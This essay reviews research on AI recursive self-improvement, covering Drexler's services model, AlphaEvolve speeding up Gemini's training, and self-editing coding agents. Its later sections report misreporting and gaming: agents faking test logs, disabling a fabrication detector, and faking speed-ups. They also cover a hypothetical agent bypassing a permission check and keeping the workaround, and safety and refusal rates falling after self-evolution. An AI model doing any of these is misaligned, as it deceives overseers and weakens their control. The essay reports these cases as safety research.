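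This removes one incentive to manipulate people, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is good. If V leaves out some harm that nobody thought to measure, the adviser can still recommend a plan that causes it. Drexler acknowledges that a good plan depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment. He also warns that customers may prefer the flattering adviser, so competition could undo the benefit.

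### The pressure to remove people

Ngo expects companies to remove people from the process because people slow it down. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI system proposes or on how another carries it out. The separate services would then merge into one system that makes the decisions, possibly with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

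In the report, Drexler argues that the pressure to hand decisions to AI is weaker than it looks. People will hand over decisions in missile defence and high-frequency trading, where speed matters. Strategy is slower, and a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also offer excellent options for people to choose from quickly. Even a strategy that people approve slowly can include very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does.

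He is probably right that leaders will want to keep their authority, but it is less clear how much control that authority will give them. Shah compared the future executive to a driver who follows a navigation app but checks that it isn't leading onto a closed road. Ngo answered that the AI system would then be doing the executive's job, while the person did the job of a board of directors. A board can dismiss an executive, but it often learns about a bad decision only after the executive has made it.

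### Why would nobody build the agent?

Drexler argues that AGI agents offer "no compelling value", because services could do everything useful that an agent could. Dai asked why someone wouldn't connect a few services into an agent, or use services to design one, as soon as that was possible.

The question is a problem for the plan to prepare defences, because that plan needs a period in which superhuman services exist and dangerous agents don't. Drexler gives reasons to think that services will come first, but his reasons are consistent with a lead of only two weeks, which would be too short to prepare anything. A chance to seize power before the defences were ready would also give people a motive to build an agent quickly. Dai also doubted that the helpful services would arrive in time. Many protective services seem to need broad judgement about people and society, while many dangerous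 ones need only technical skill, so the dangerous ones might well come first.

In partial defence, Shah argued that the training methods of the time produced systems that planned over short periods, and that connecting several of them wouldn't automatically produce one that planned over decades. Drexler likewise thought that AGI agents would need conceptual breakthroughs that services did not.

Dai's argument was stronger. The argument about value applies only to customers who want a task done and don't care how. Other people want an agent out of curiosity, ambition or a wish for power, and Drexler himself names curiosity and the widespread desire to achieve AGI as reasons to expect one. The proposed delay also now looks much shorter, because a general language model needs only a fairly simple harness to work as an agent.

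### What general language models changed

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section and judged that its abstract model still fitted well, even though the technology had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated.

The claim that recursive improvement needs no self-modifying agent has held up best. By 2023 developers were using language models to generate training data for other models and to give feedback on those models' answers, without any model having to rewrite itself. Language models also learn a lot about the world without acting in it, which supports the distinction between learning and use. They can predict fairly well what people will approve of, as hoped in the report.

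In 2023 Drexler still thought that strongly recursive basic research had not begun. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* places AI development in the early stages of it, and expects research tasks to be fully automated eventually. One of its examples is automatic differentiation, software that works out the calculations for training a neural network. Researchers used to do this by hand for each kind of network, and automating it let them try many more designs. Another example is the search for good training settings, where better methods often cut the computation needed at least tenfold compared with trying every combination.

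Both count as recursive improvement because they reduce the work that later improvements take. But automatic differentiation is ordinary software, so it isn't an example of AI doing the work. The essay makes a good case that the loop exists, but its case that the loop is fast is much weaker because it doesn't estimate how much all these tools together have sped up research.

Drexler's prediction about specialised systems fared worse. He had expected different systems to provide different services, but a single kind of model turned out to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 he accepted that this weakened his argument that one system with many abilities would be much harder to build than many systems with one ability each. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them even though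 services had made them less valuable. He kept his point about roles, because a general model can do a narrow job after some extra training or with the right instructions, so generality makes specialisation easier. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* therefore gives general models the jobs that people used to do in the loop, such as understanding requests, choosing tools and reviewing results.

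This helps with coverage, because one model can fill many of the gaps between specialised tools, and step 4 of the argument no longer requires a separate invention for each research task. But it damages the safety case, which relied on the components being unable to do much outside their tasks. In 2019 Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle, and that abilities far from a system's task would be reliably absent. A general language model can do both, so an inspector can no longer infer its abilities from its job. A developer who wants a translator that can't also write malicious code now has to train that ability out, or keep the translator from accessing any computer that could run the code.

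## AlphaEvolve: a composed system that sped up its own model's training

AlphaEvolve is a composed system in which language models rewrite computer programs and ordinary software tests the results. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025, after its engineers had used it to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. This is a real case of the loop that Drexler described, although it cut Gemini's training time by only about 1 per cent.

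### The parts

To start a run, a user supplies a complete program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The user also supplies the evaluator, which can return several scores for each candidate program. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of searching for the largest graph (a network of points and links) with a given property. Here the evaluator runs the candidate program, checks that the graph it builds has the property, and returns the graph's size.

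The system then repeats four steps:

1. A prompt sampler takes a program from a database and puts it into a prompt, together with other programs that did well and their scores.
2. A language model proposes an edit, in the form of a piece of code to find and a piece to put in its place. The 2025 system used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and supplied most of the ideas, while Gemini 2.0 Pro was slower and occasionally supplied a better one.
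3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it. Users can put the easy tests first, so that bad programs never reach the expensive ones. Testing a single candidate can take around 100 hours of computing.
4. The database stores the program with its scores and selects what to build on next. It keeps some variety as well as the leaders, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that a later one needs.

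No part of AlphaEvolve modifies itself. Gemini stays the same throughout a run, and its later edits are better only because its prompts contain better programs. The one partial exception is that Gemini can also write instructions for its own prompts, and a second database keeps the instructions that work well. AlphaEvolve can therefore change the wording of its prompts but not the rest of its scaffold, unlike the coding agents that edit their own scaffolds.

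Much of AlphaEvolve's ability comes from combining its parts. Novikov and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested the system on finding ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps. The results were significantly worse when the models always received the original program instead of the best programs found so far. They were also worse when the system used only a small model.

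AlphaEvolve works better with better language models, unlike FunSearch, the 2023 DeepMind system it grew out of. FunSearch could improve one Python function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of outputs from small language models, and larger models didn't help. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of outputs. FunSearch could have reduced the compute needed to train its own language model, but a smarter successor to that model would not have improved FunSearch.

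### One optimisation from start to finish

Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices. A kernel is a small program that carries out such an operation on a chip. Google's engineers wanted to speed up an important kernel used to train Gemini.

A large matrix doesn't fit into the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts it into tiles and works through them. If both matrices have 8,192 rows and columns, a kernel using square tiles 128 numbers wide has to fetch each number 64 times. With tiles 512 wide, it fetches each number only 16 times, but each tile takes up 16 times as much memory. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip. Engineers can search for it again whenever the shapes change, which interrupts their work, or write a general rule for choosing it, which is hard.

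They gave AlphaEvolve the job of writing the rule:

1. They automatically collected realistic matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, and set half of them aside.
2. AlphaEvolve proposed tiling rules, and the evaluator timed the kernel with each rule on real chips, using the other half of the shapes. A shorter running time was the whole goal.
3. The engineers tested the resulting rule on the shapes that they had set aside, to make sure that it worked beyond the examples it came from.
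4. They put the rule into use in training Gemini.

With AlphaEvolve's rule, the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the rule experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than that.

The job also took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as weeks, so the amount of time saved is uncertain.

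The evaluator could be simple because the engineers let AlphaEvolve change how the kernel divided the work but not the calculation itself. No candidate could therefore get a faster time by computing the wrong answer. *Sol-H3* (2026), which describes AI agents that speed up another company's generative model, uses the same precaution. Without it, an agent might skip some of the steps the model is supposed to run and report the result as a speed-up.

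### Other savings at Google

The data-centre result reached more of Google's computers than the kernel did. Google's scheduling software, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of processors may still have plenty of memory, but no job can use it. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The formula is

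score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the machine with the highest score has priority. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job uses up processors and memory evenly.

For example, suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 5 processors and 160 gigabytes free scores about −9. The lower score is appropriate because the job would leave that machine with 144 gigabytes of memory free but only one processor.

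The engineers tried the formula in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. This helps AI research only to the extent that Google uses the recovered computing power for that research.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel, which does the core calculation in most language models, by 32 per cent for one heavily used model. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other design software independently caught the same waste later in the process.

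### The mathematics

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement for such matrices in 56 years. Across more than 50 other open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

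The Gemini kernel sped up training by dividing the same arithmetic as before into better-chosen pieces. The new multiplication method is a separate result and did not contribute to this speedup.

A result from August 2026 gives an unusually exact breakdown of what people and AlphaEvolve each contributed. The number of steps needed to multiply two very large n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60 per cent of the improvement came from people, who restated the problem so that a larger version became solvable and designed a new method for solving it. AlphaEvolve then refined that method and produced the other 40 per cent.

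### What 2026 added

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. In Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon. This looks like a more substantial contribution than removing unnecessary bits, as it did in 2025, although Google gives no figure for the savings. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months.

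Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest language-type models. That is far more than the 1 per cent gain for Gemini, probably because Google's experts had already tuned Gemini's training for years and Klarna's code had more inefficiencies, which a company can remove only once.

Other companies have built similar systems. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports a case study in which Meta's system of the same name cut kernel development from weeks to hours and produced kernels that mostly ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Researchers have started to search for better learning algorithms as well as faster code. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes POISE, a system that looks for new ways to train language models by trial and error. A better training algorithm could make the next model more capable, which a faster kernel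 can't do directly.

### Where the loop closes, and who closes it

AlphaEvolve used Gemini to find the tiling rule, which then sped up Gemini's training. The rule did not improve the copies of Gemini that proposed it, but later versions cost slightly less to train and could then power later versions of AlphaEvolve.

This loop still needs people. AlphaEvolve automated proposing thousands of changes and testing each one. People chose to improve this kernel by changing its tiling rule, built the timing test, put the winning rule into use, trained the next Gemini and connected it to AlphaEvolve.

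Setting up the problem can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to write down and scores that led to valid solutions. An expert may not realize that a condition is necessary until the system produces a high-scoring solution that violates it. The kernel was fairly easy to set up because everyone agreed on what faster meant. The system can't work on some research questions at all because nobody has an automatic way to score the answers.

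### Ten generations at 1 per cent

Suppose that every new generation of Gemini cut training time by a further 1 per cent. After ten generations, training would take

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

of the original time, a saving of about 9.6 per cent. If the first run took 100 days, the run after ten improvements would take just over 90. The savings multiply, but they don't accelerate. The first improvement saves one day and the tenth saves about 0.91 of a day, because there is less left to save.

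That is slow compared with ordinary progress in AI. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year, so the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two thirds annually. They attribute most of this to many small changes that add up. At that rate, a 1 per cent saving is worth about three days of normal progress, and all ten generations together are worth about a month. But about 110 separate savings of 1 per cent in one year would match the entire trend, so a system that could find them in every part of the training process would matter, even though each saving is trivial.

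For the gains to accelerate, each improvement would have to make the next one larger or quicker to find. If the savings doubled with each generation, from 1 per cent to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, six generations would cut training time by about half. Several things would have to differ from the kernel case for anything like that to happen.

The saved training time would improve AlphaEvolve only if Google used it to make Gemini better. A Gemini that took 1 per cent less time to train but had the same abilities would propose the same edits. Even if Google used the saved time to train the model for 1 per cent longer, the improvement would probably be too small to notice. Novikov and colleagues suggest the more direct route of training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve achieved with the current one, so that the new model learns to produce such results with less searching.

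The better model would then have to improve at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find. A single target can run out quickly, as with the kernel, where optimization could never have saved more than 5 per cent of training time. The system would need a steady supply of new targets, and people currently have to write an evaluator for each one.

The rounds would also have to be shorter. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and estimated that an improvement took months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats this delay, the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of progress as separate quantities. If a round takes six months, ten rounds take five years, however well the search goes.

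AI's work at Google now goes beyond optimizations like the kernel. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models. He was including AI that designs models, generates training data and finds bugs, so his statement gives little indication of how much program search contributes.

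### Parts that nobody built for self-improvement

AlphaEvolve is weak evidence that a composed system can improve itself recursively even when none of its parts was designed to. Google built Gemini as a general model, the timing test measures how long a kernel takes to run, and the database stores programs. The same system found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, which is of no use for training Gemini. It helped improve its own model because engineers had it optimize a kernel used in Gemini's training. Inspecting the parts beforehand would not have revealed any difference between the two jobs.

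How recursive this was depends on what one counts as the system. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* classes AlphaEvolve as a fixed improvement loop, because the programs it keeps don't change how it looks for the next one. That is correct for a single run. Over several generations of Gemini, the wider system of AlphaEvolve, Gemini and Google's engineers takes slightly fewer resources to improve, so it barely meets the definition of recursive improvement. Nothing in the published results suggests that the improvement was accelerating.

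Two objections limit the conclusion. The engineers knew they were speeding up Gemini, so this wasn't accidental self-improvement. And Gemini is a narrow component only because the scaffold gives it a narrow job. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system built only for matrix multiplication, could not have moved on to tiling rules or data centres. The case therefore supports Drexler's claim that no part has to modify itself, but it doesn't show that strictly narrow parts could do enough of the work.

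Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve and choose what to apply it to. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) mentions the training of large AI models among the problems AlphaEvolve suits. For that use, a customer needs some training code and a way to score it.

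## Coding agents that rewrite their own programs

A coding agent is a language model whose scaffold lets it read files, edit them and run commands. It can therefore edit that scaffold like any other code. AlphaEvolve could edit only the prompts in its scaffold. Since 2025, several research groups have built agents that can edit more of theirs, and these experiments come closest to a direct test of whether self-modification leads to recursive improvement.

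Most of these agents share a design. The language model stays fixed, partly because retraining one is expensive. The agent may change the scaffold, including its tools and prompts, how it handles long files, and what it does after a failed attempt. The system then runs each new version on a benchmark of programming tasks with automatic tests and uses the scores to choose which versions to edit next.

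An agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing its own scaffold, since that is a programming task. Each improvement could then help the agent make the next one. This is plausible, but several of the experiments below suggest that the link between programming skill and self-editing skill is weak.

### Proof or testing

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter kind of self-rewriting program, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its goal. While it does its normal work, it also searches for a proof that a rewrite would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone. If it finds one, it makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the machine, including the proof search. *Goedel Machines* contains a theorem that such rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits of what the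 machine can prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so a Gödel machine would miss some rewrites that would help.

The practical obstacle is much bigger, because proving that a new search tool would help a coding agent requires proving how a huge neural network will respond to the tool on tasks that nobody has seen yet. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a testing tool that suits one setup and confuses the agent in another. They replaced the proof with an experiment, making the change and then scoring the agent on a benchmark. This works today but gives a much weaker guarantee, because a benchmark covers only the tasks in it, while a proof would cover everything that follows from a rewrite, including its effect on later rewrites.

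### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent. Its model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent. An archive holds every working version so far. A version's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
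2. Propose a change. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and suggests one feature to add.
3. Edit. The parent receives the suggestion as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test. The child tries 10 tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it is worse than its parent. Promising versions go on to larger sets of tasks.

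Eighty rounds on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real bug reports in Python projects, took about two weeks. The best version solved 50 per cent of the tasks, up from 20 per cent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, used the model o3-mini for the tests. The score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The changes were the sort a competent engineer would make. The agent learned to view part of a file and to replace a single string instead of the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The details of a change mattered a lot. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) cites two versions that both set out to add finer-grained editing, one of which scored 23.3 per cent and the other 40.5.

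Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. The Polyglot figures here come from a set of 50 tasks.

| Run | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Always edit the highest-scoring version | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, always edit the latest working version | 23% | 14% |

The third row matters most for recursion. In that run, the versions improved but the agent that edited them did not, and the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Better editors therefore account for at most 11 of the 30 points. On Polyglot, the gap between the two is 10 points, or five tasks out of 50. Chance probably doesn't explain this gap, since three repeats of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

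The archive made a larger difference. Without it, a bad edit became the starting point for all later ones, and the system made no progress on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench version scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The fourth row shows a setup that imitates SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, an earlier system by Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison that always builds on its best version.

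The improvements partly carried over to other models. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19 per cent with the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one, while o3-mini went from 23 to 33 per cent. On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold gave almost no benefit, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet going from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8. Zhang and colleagues cite both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but a gain of about one point on Polyglot seems weak evidence for that.

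People wrote the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, picked the benchmarks and supplied the model. The system could not edit any of these, and they stayed fixed throughout.

### A good score is a poor guide to good descendants

If agents that program better also edit themselves better, the versions with the highest scores should have the best descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this on two systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, by correlating the scores that guide each system with the best result later found among a version's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA. On Polyglot, the figures were 0.383 and 0.274. A correlation of 0.285 means the scores account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the descendants' best results.

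Their alternative is to judge a version by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. They define a version's clade metaproductivity as the score one can expect from the best agent in its clade at the end of the run. Nobody knows that in advance, so the system estimates it from the tests so far:

estimate = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade.

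Suppose version A passes 36 of 60 tasks and its three children pass 24 each, while version B passes 27 and its three children pass 33 each. A's own score is higher, at 60 per cent to B's 45. But when each version is counted together with its descendants, as a clade, A has 108 passes in 240 attempts, or 45 per cent, and B has 126, or 52.5 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually edit B next. It chooses with some randomness so that versions with few test results are sometimes picked too.

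This estimate correlated with later success at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot, after Wang and colleagues removed the test results that would have made the comparison circular. These correlations give more weight to versions with more tests. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation drops to 0.512, not far above SICA's. In practice, the new method mostly saved computing time, using less than half as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. From a starting score of 40 per cent, it reached 56.7 per cent, compared with 53.3 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks out of 60.

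Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of clade metaproductivity could act as a Gödel machine would. The proof relies on convenient assumptions, such as that searching for proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent's score counts. It shows that clade metaproductivity would be the right quantity to use in that setting, but an estimate from a few hundred tests is far from perfect knowledge.

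A productive clade isn't quite evidence of recursive gain either, because children inherit their parent's code. A version can have good descendants because it edits well or because its code is a good starting point. To separate the two explanations, someone has to test how well the version improves something outside its own lineage.

### A more direct test

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, human-written procedure turns test results into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces hyperagents, which combine the part that does tasks and the part that makes improvements in one program and can edit both.

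The researchers first let hyperagents evolve on two jobs, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing training rewards for a simulated robot. They then froze the improving part and had it produce up to 50 new agents for a job it had never seen, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. The measure was the gain in test score from the starting grader to the best new one:

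- The original, unevolved improver gained 0.0.
- Improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the first two jobs also gained 0.0.
- Improvers from the hyperagents gained 0.63.

These are medians of five runs. When the researchers transferred only the improving part and started from the original grader, the gain was still 0.62, so it came from the evolved improver. This is good evidence of recursive gain in Sunehag's sense, because the later system made a larger improvement with the same number of attempts. But some of the gain may be less impressive than it looks. The original grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and an improver that had learned to check formats would already have a big advantage. Also, the improver was working on graders in this test rather than on itself.

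The more important question is whether such gains build on each other. In a longer test, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents edit themselves for 200 rounds on the mathematics job. Those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, which is not a statistically significant difference. Earlier experience seems to give a head start, but this test shows no sign that it makes improvement accelerate, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it does.

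### AIDE²: eight days against two years

The company Weco tried a similar loop on an agent built for AI research. *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (The Innermost Loop, 2026) relayed Weco's announcement as the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in September, gives a fuller and more careful account.

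The system, AIDE², has an outer agent that rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent works on AI research tasks such as training a model to a target, designing an algorithm or improving another agent's scaffold. Every version of the inner agent gets the same amount of money to spend on each task, so it can't score higher by using more computing power. The inner agent sees only public scores while it works, and the outer loop ranks versions by hidden scores.

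Over eight days the outer agent made 99 proposals, and the loop accepted seven. The hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its engineers had spent two years developing, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more runs accepted two and four changes, respectively.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the resulting agents on four outside benchmarks that they had not used to choose versions. These covered optimisation problems from programming contests, machine-learning competitions, changes to real research code and the core of a weather-forecasting model. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four, but an earlier version did better than the final one on two of them.

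Many of the gains came from simple improvements to how the agent tracked past work and chose what to try next. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt and nearly always refined its best solution so far. The final agent read a short summary instead and kept several approaches going, and its prompts were about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks. Other changes had no effect, including a new rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. A replay showed that the rule had never changed a choice.

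Comparing eight days with two years is misleading because the loop that beat two years of engineering used the product of that work, Weco's production agent, as its outer agent.

This also affects whether AIDE² showed recursive gain. The production agent made every rewrite in the eight-day run, so the inner agent got better at research but never used its new skill to rewrite itself. This resembles the run in the earlier table in which the starting agent makes every edit.

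Srikanth and colleagues separately tested whether an improved agent is better at running the outer loop. They had the best version from the first 50 steps run it and compared the results with the production agent's, using three runs each. The average scores ended at 0.780 and 0.782. The new agent got near its final score after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40. This suggests the new agent may be faster, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much. AIDE² therefore shows that an automated loop can improve a research agent, but not whether the improved agent runs the loop better.

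### Ouroboros: self-editing in daily use

The experiments so far had fixed tasks and an end date, but the coding agent Ouroboros keeps editing itself while people use it. In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) describe a copy named Hope that ran for 161 days, communicated with about 3,600 people by chat, voice and email, and made 1,085 changes to its own code.

Users can complain or suggest features, but Hope decides what to work on. When people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check. It also found that its deep reviews were failing because they contained more text than the model could take in, and rewrote the part of its program that assembled them. Other language models review each change before it takes effect, and recently blocked 63.5 per cent of attempts. The operator keeps a spending limit and a stop command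 outside Hope's control.

Ouroboros scored 87 per cent on a benchmark of hard command-line tasks. But Razzhigaev and colleagues ran the benchmarks on frozen versions with self-editing switched off, so we can't tell from the scores how much self-editing contributed. On a set of harder programming tasks, Ouroboros solved 58.2 per cent and OpenAI's Codex solved 59.4 per cent using the same model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hope shows that an agent can rewrite itself for five months without breaking, but it is not a test of recursive gain.

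### How scores rise without improvement

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring versions of an agent will also keep some that only appear better. The simplest cause is luck. If 80 equally good versions each had a 40 per cent chance of passing each of 60 tasks, the luckiest would typically score about 55 per cent. The loop would record a gain of about 15 points even though nothing had improved, so careful experiments retest the top-scoring versions on new tasks.

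A version can also learn habits that help only on the benchmark, or it can interfere with the measurement itself. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* gives two examples. In one, the agent wrote a false record of having run its tests, then later read the record and treated it as proof that its code worked. In the other, the researchers asked the system to reduce this kind of fabrication, and some versions disabled the detector instead. The researchers caught this because they had logged every change.

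By contrast, reward hacking fell in AIDE². Srikanth and colleagues asked each version to speed up small programs for graphics chips, then checked whether the speed-up survived when the programs ran inside a real training job. Of 38 cases, the starting agent's results failed this check in 21 (55 per cent), the final agent's in 12 (32 per cent) and the production agent's in 15 (39 per cent), so the final agent's lead over the production agent is only three cases. Nobody had told the loop to reduce reward hacking. The hidden scores are a likely reason for the drop, since a trick that raises only the public score doesn't help a version survive, but Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes were responsible.

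### Does safety survive the rewriting?

A change can raise an agent's benchmark score without gaming the benchmark and still make the agent less safe. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that bypasses a permission check to finish a job. If it doesn't keep the workaround, the harm ends there. If it saves the workaround as a reusable skill and gets a high score, later versions will inherit it, and a model trained on their work may learn it too. The benchmark would show only the increase in productivity.

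*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compares four models before and after they trained on data they had generated. Scores on three tests of safe behaviour fell in all twelve comparisons, by between 3 and 12 percentage points. The refusal rate for requests for dangerous code fell much further, from 31.3 to 0.6 per cent in one model and from 32.5 to 5.0 per cent in another. An agent that operates a computer completed unsafe tasks 39.5 per cent of the time before it evolved and 55.3 per cent afterwards.

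These numbers are worrying, but they come from only two points in time, so they can't show whether the decline was steady over many rounds or happened sharply at the start. Ordinary further training can also weaken a model's refusals. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that nobody has established how often safety drifts when there is no attacker. To find out, researchers would need to run a loop on harmless material, give every version the same safety tests, and record which changes the loop rejected as well as which it kept. The survey also cites a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, a system can't evolve continuously, stay completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged all at once. If that holds in practice, some outside check has to stay in place for as long as the loop runs.

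### Changing the weights as well

A few systems in 2026 changed more than their scaffold. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* (2026) describes SIA, a system from the company Hexo Labs that updates both an agent's scaffold and its weights in one loop. According to Clauday's *An Agent That Rewrites Both Its Code and Its Brain*, SIA beat the previous best results on three unrelated tasks, and one of its results was a program for graphics chips that ran in 1,017 microseconds instead of 1,161.

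SIA updates the weights of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which runs the learning agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chooses the changes, but its own weights stay fixed. The models in *Your Agent May Misevolve* changed themselves by training on their own data, but they did not redesign the training method.

An agent that could reliably improve training methods would have a way around the limits of a fixed model. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests for this ability by giving coding agents ten research projects and asking them to improve the training algorithm in each, with four hours on a graphics chip per project. The agents sometimes succeed, but not reliably.

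### How much a fixed model limits the scaffold

The model limits a scaffold-editing loop in two ways, because it both does the tasks and proposes the edits. The Polyglot results give a rough idea of how much the model matters. Eighty rounds of self-editing raised o3-mini's score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, slightly below the 32.0 per cent that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in the crude original scaffold with no self-editing.

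On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original scaffold but far better in the evolved one. This is probably because a bad scaffold wastes much of a model's ability, and editing the scaffold recovers it. For example, an agent that has to replace a whole file to fix one line will fail at many tasks that its model could otherwise solve. Recovering this ability can produce big gains, but they are limited by how much the original scaffold wasted.

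The size of the gains fits this. The Darwin Gödel Machine started at 20 per cent on SWE-bench and gained 30 points. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, in a much longer run with the newer GPT-5 mini, started at 53.2 per cent on the full set of 500 tasks and gained 8.2 points. On a related benchmark, its edits raised GPT-5 mini from 44 to 49 per cent, and switching to the larger GPT-5 then added 8.3 points. A fixed benchmark also limits the gains. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes self-improving agents that slow down or stall once they have learned everything their test can measure, and proposes a way around this.

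In principle, an agent that rewrites its scaffold could also change its underlying model. Scaffolds are programs in a general-purpose language, so one could contain code that trains a new model, which Zhang and colleagues name as a next step for the Darwin Gödel Machine. A scaffold can also call a different model. Razzhigaev and colleagues treat model switching as a safety problem, because an agent that chooses its own model could become more capable, or less inclined to refuse, through one small settings change. In Ouroboros, a switch therefore counts as a configuration change that people can audit.

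While the model stays fixed, the gains from editing its scaffold will probably level off, as AlphaZero's gains from training did. A new model makes further gains possible, and in nearly all of these experiments the new models came from companies that had trained them separately.

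## AI laboratories in 2026: how much of AI research AI now does

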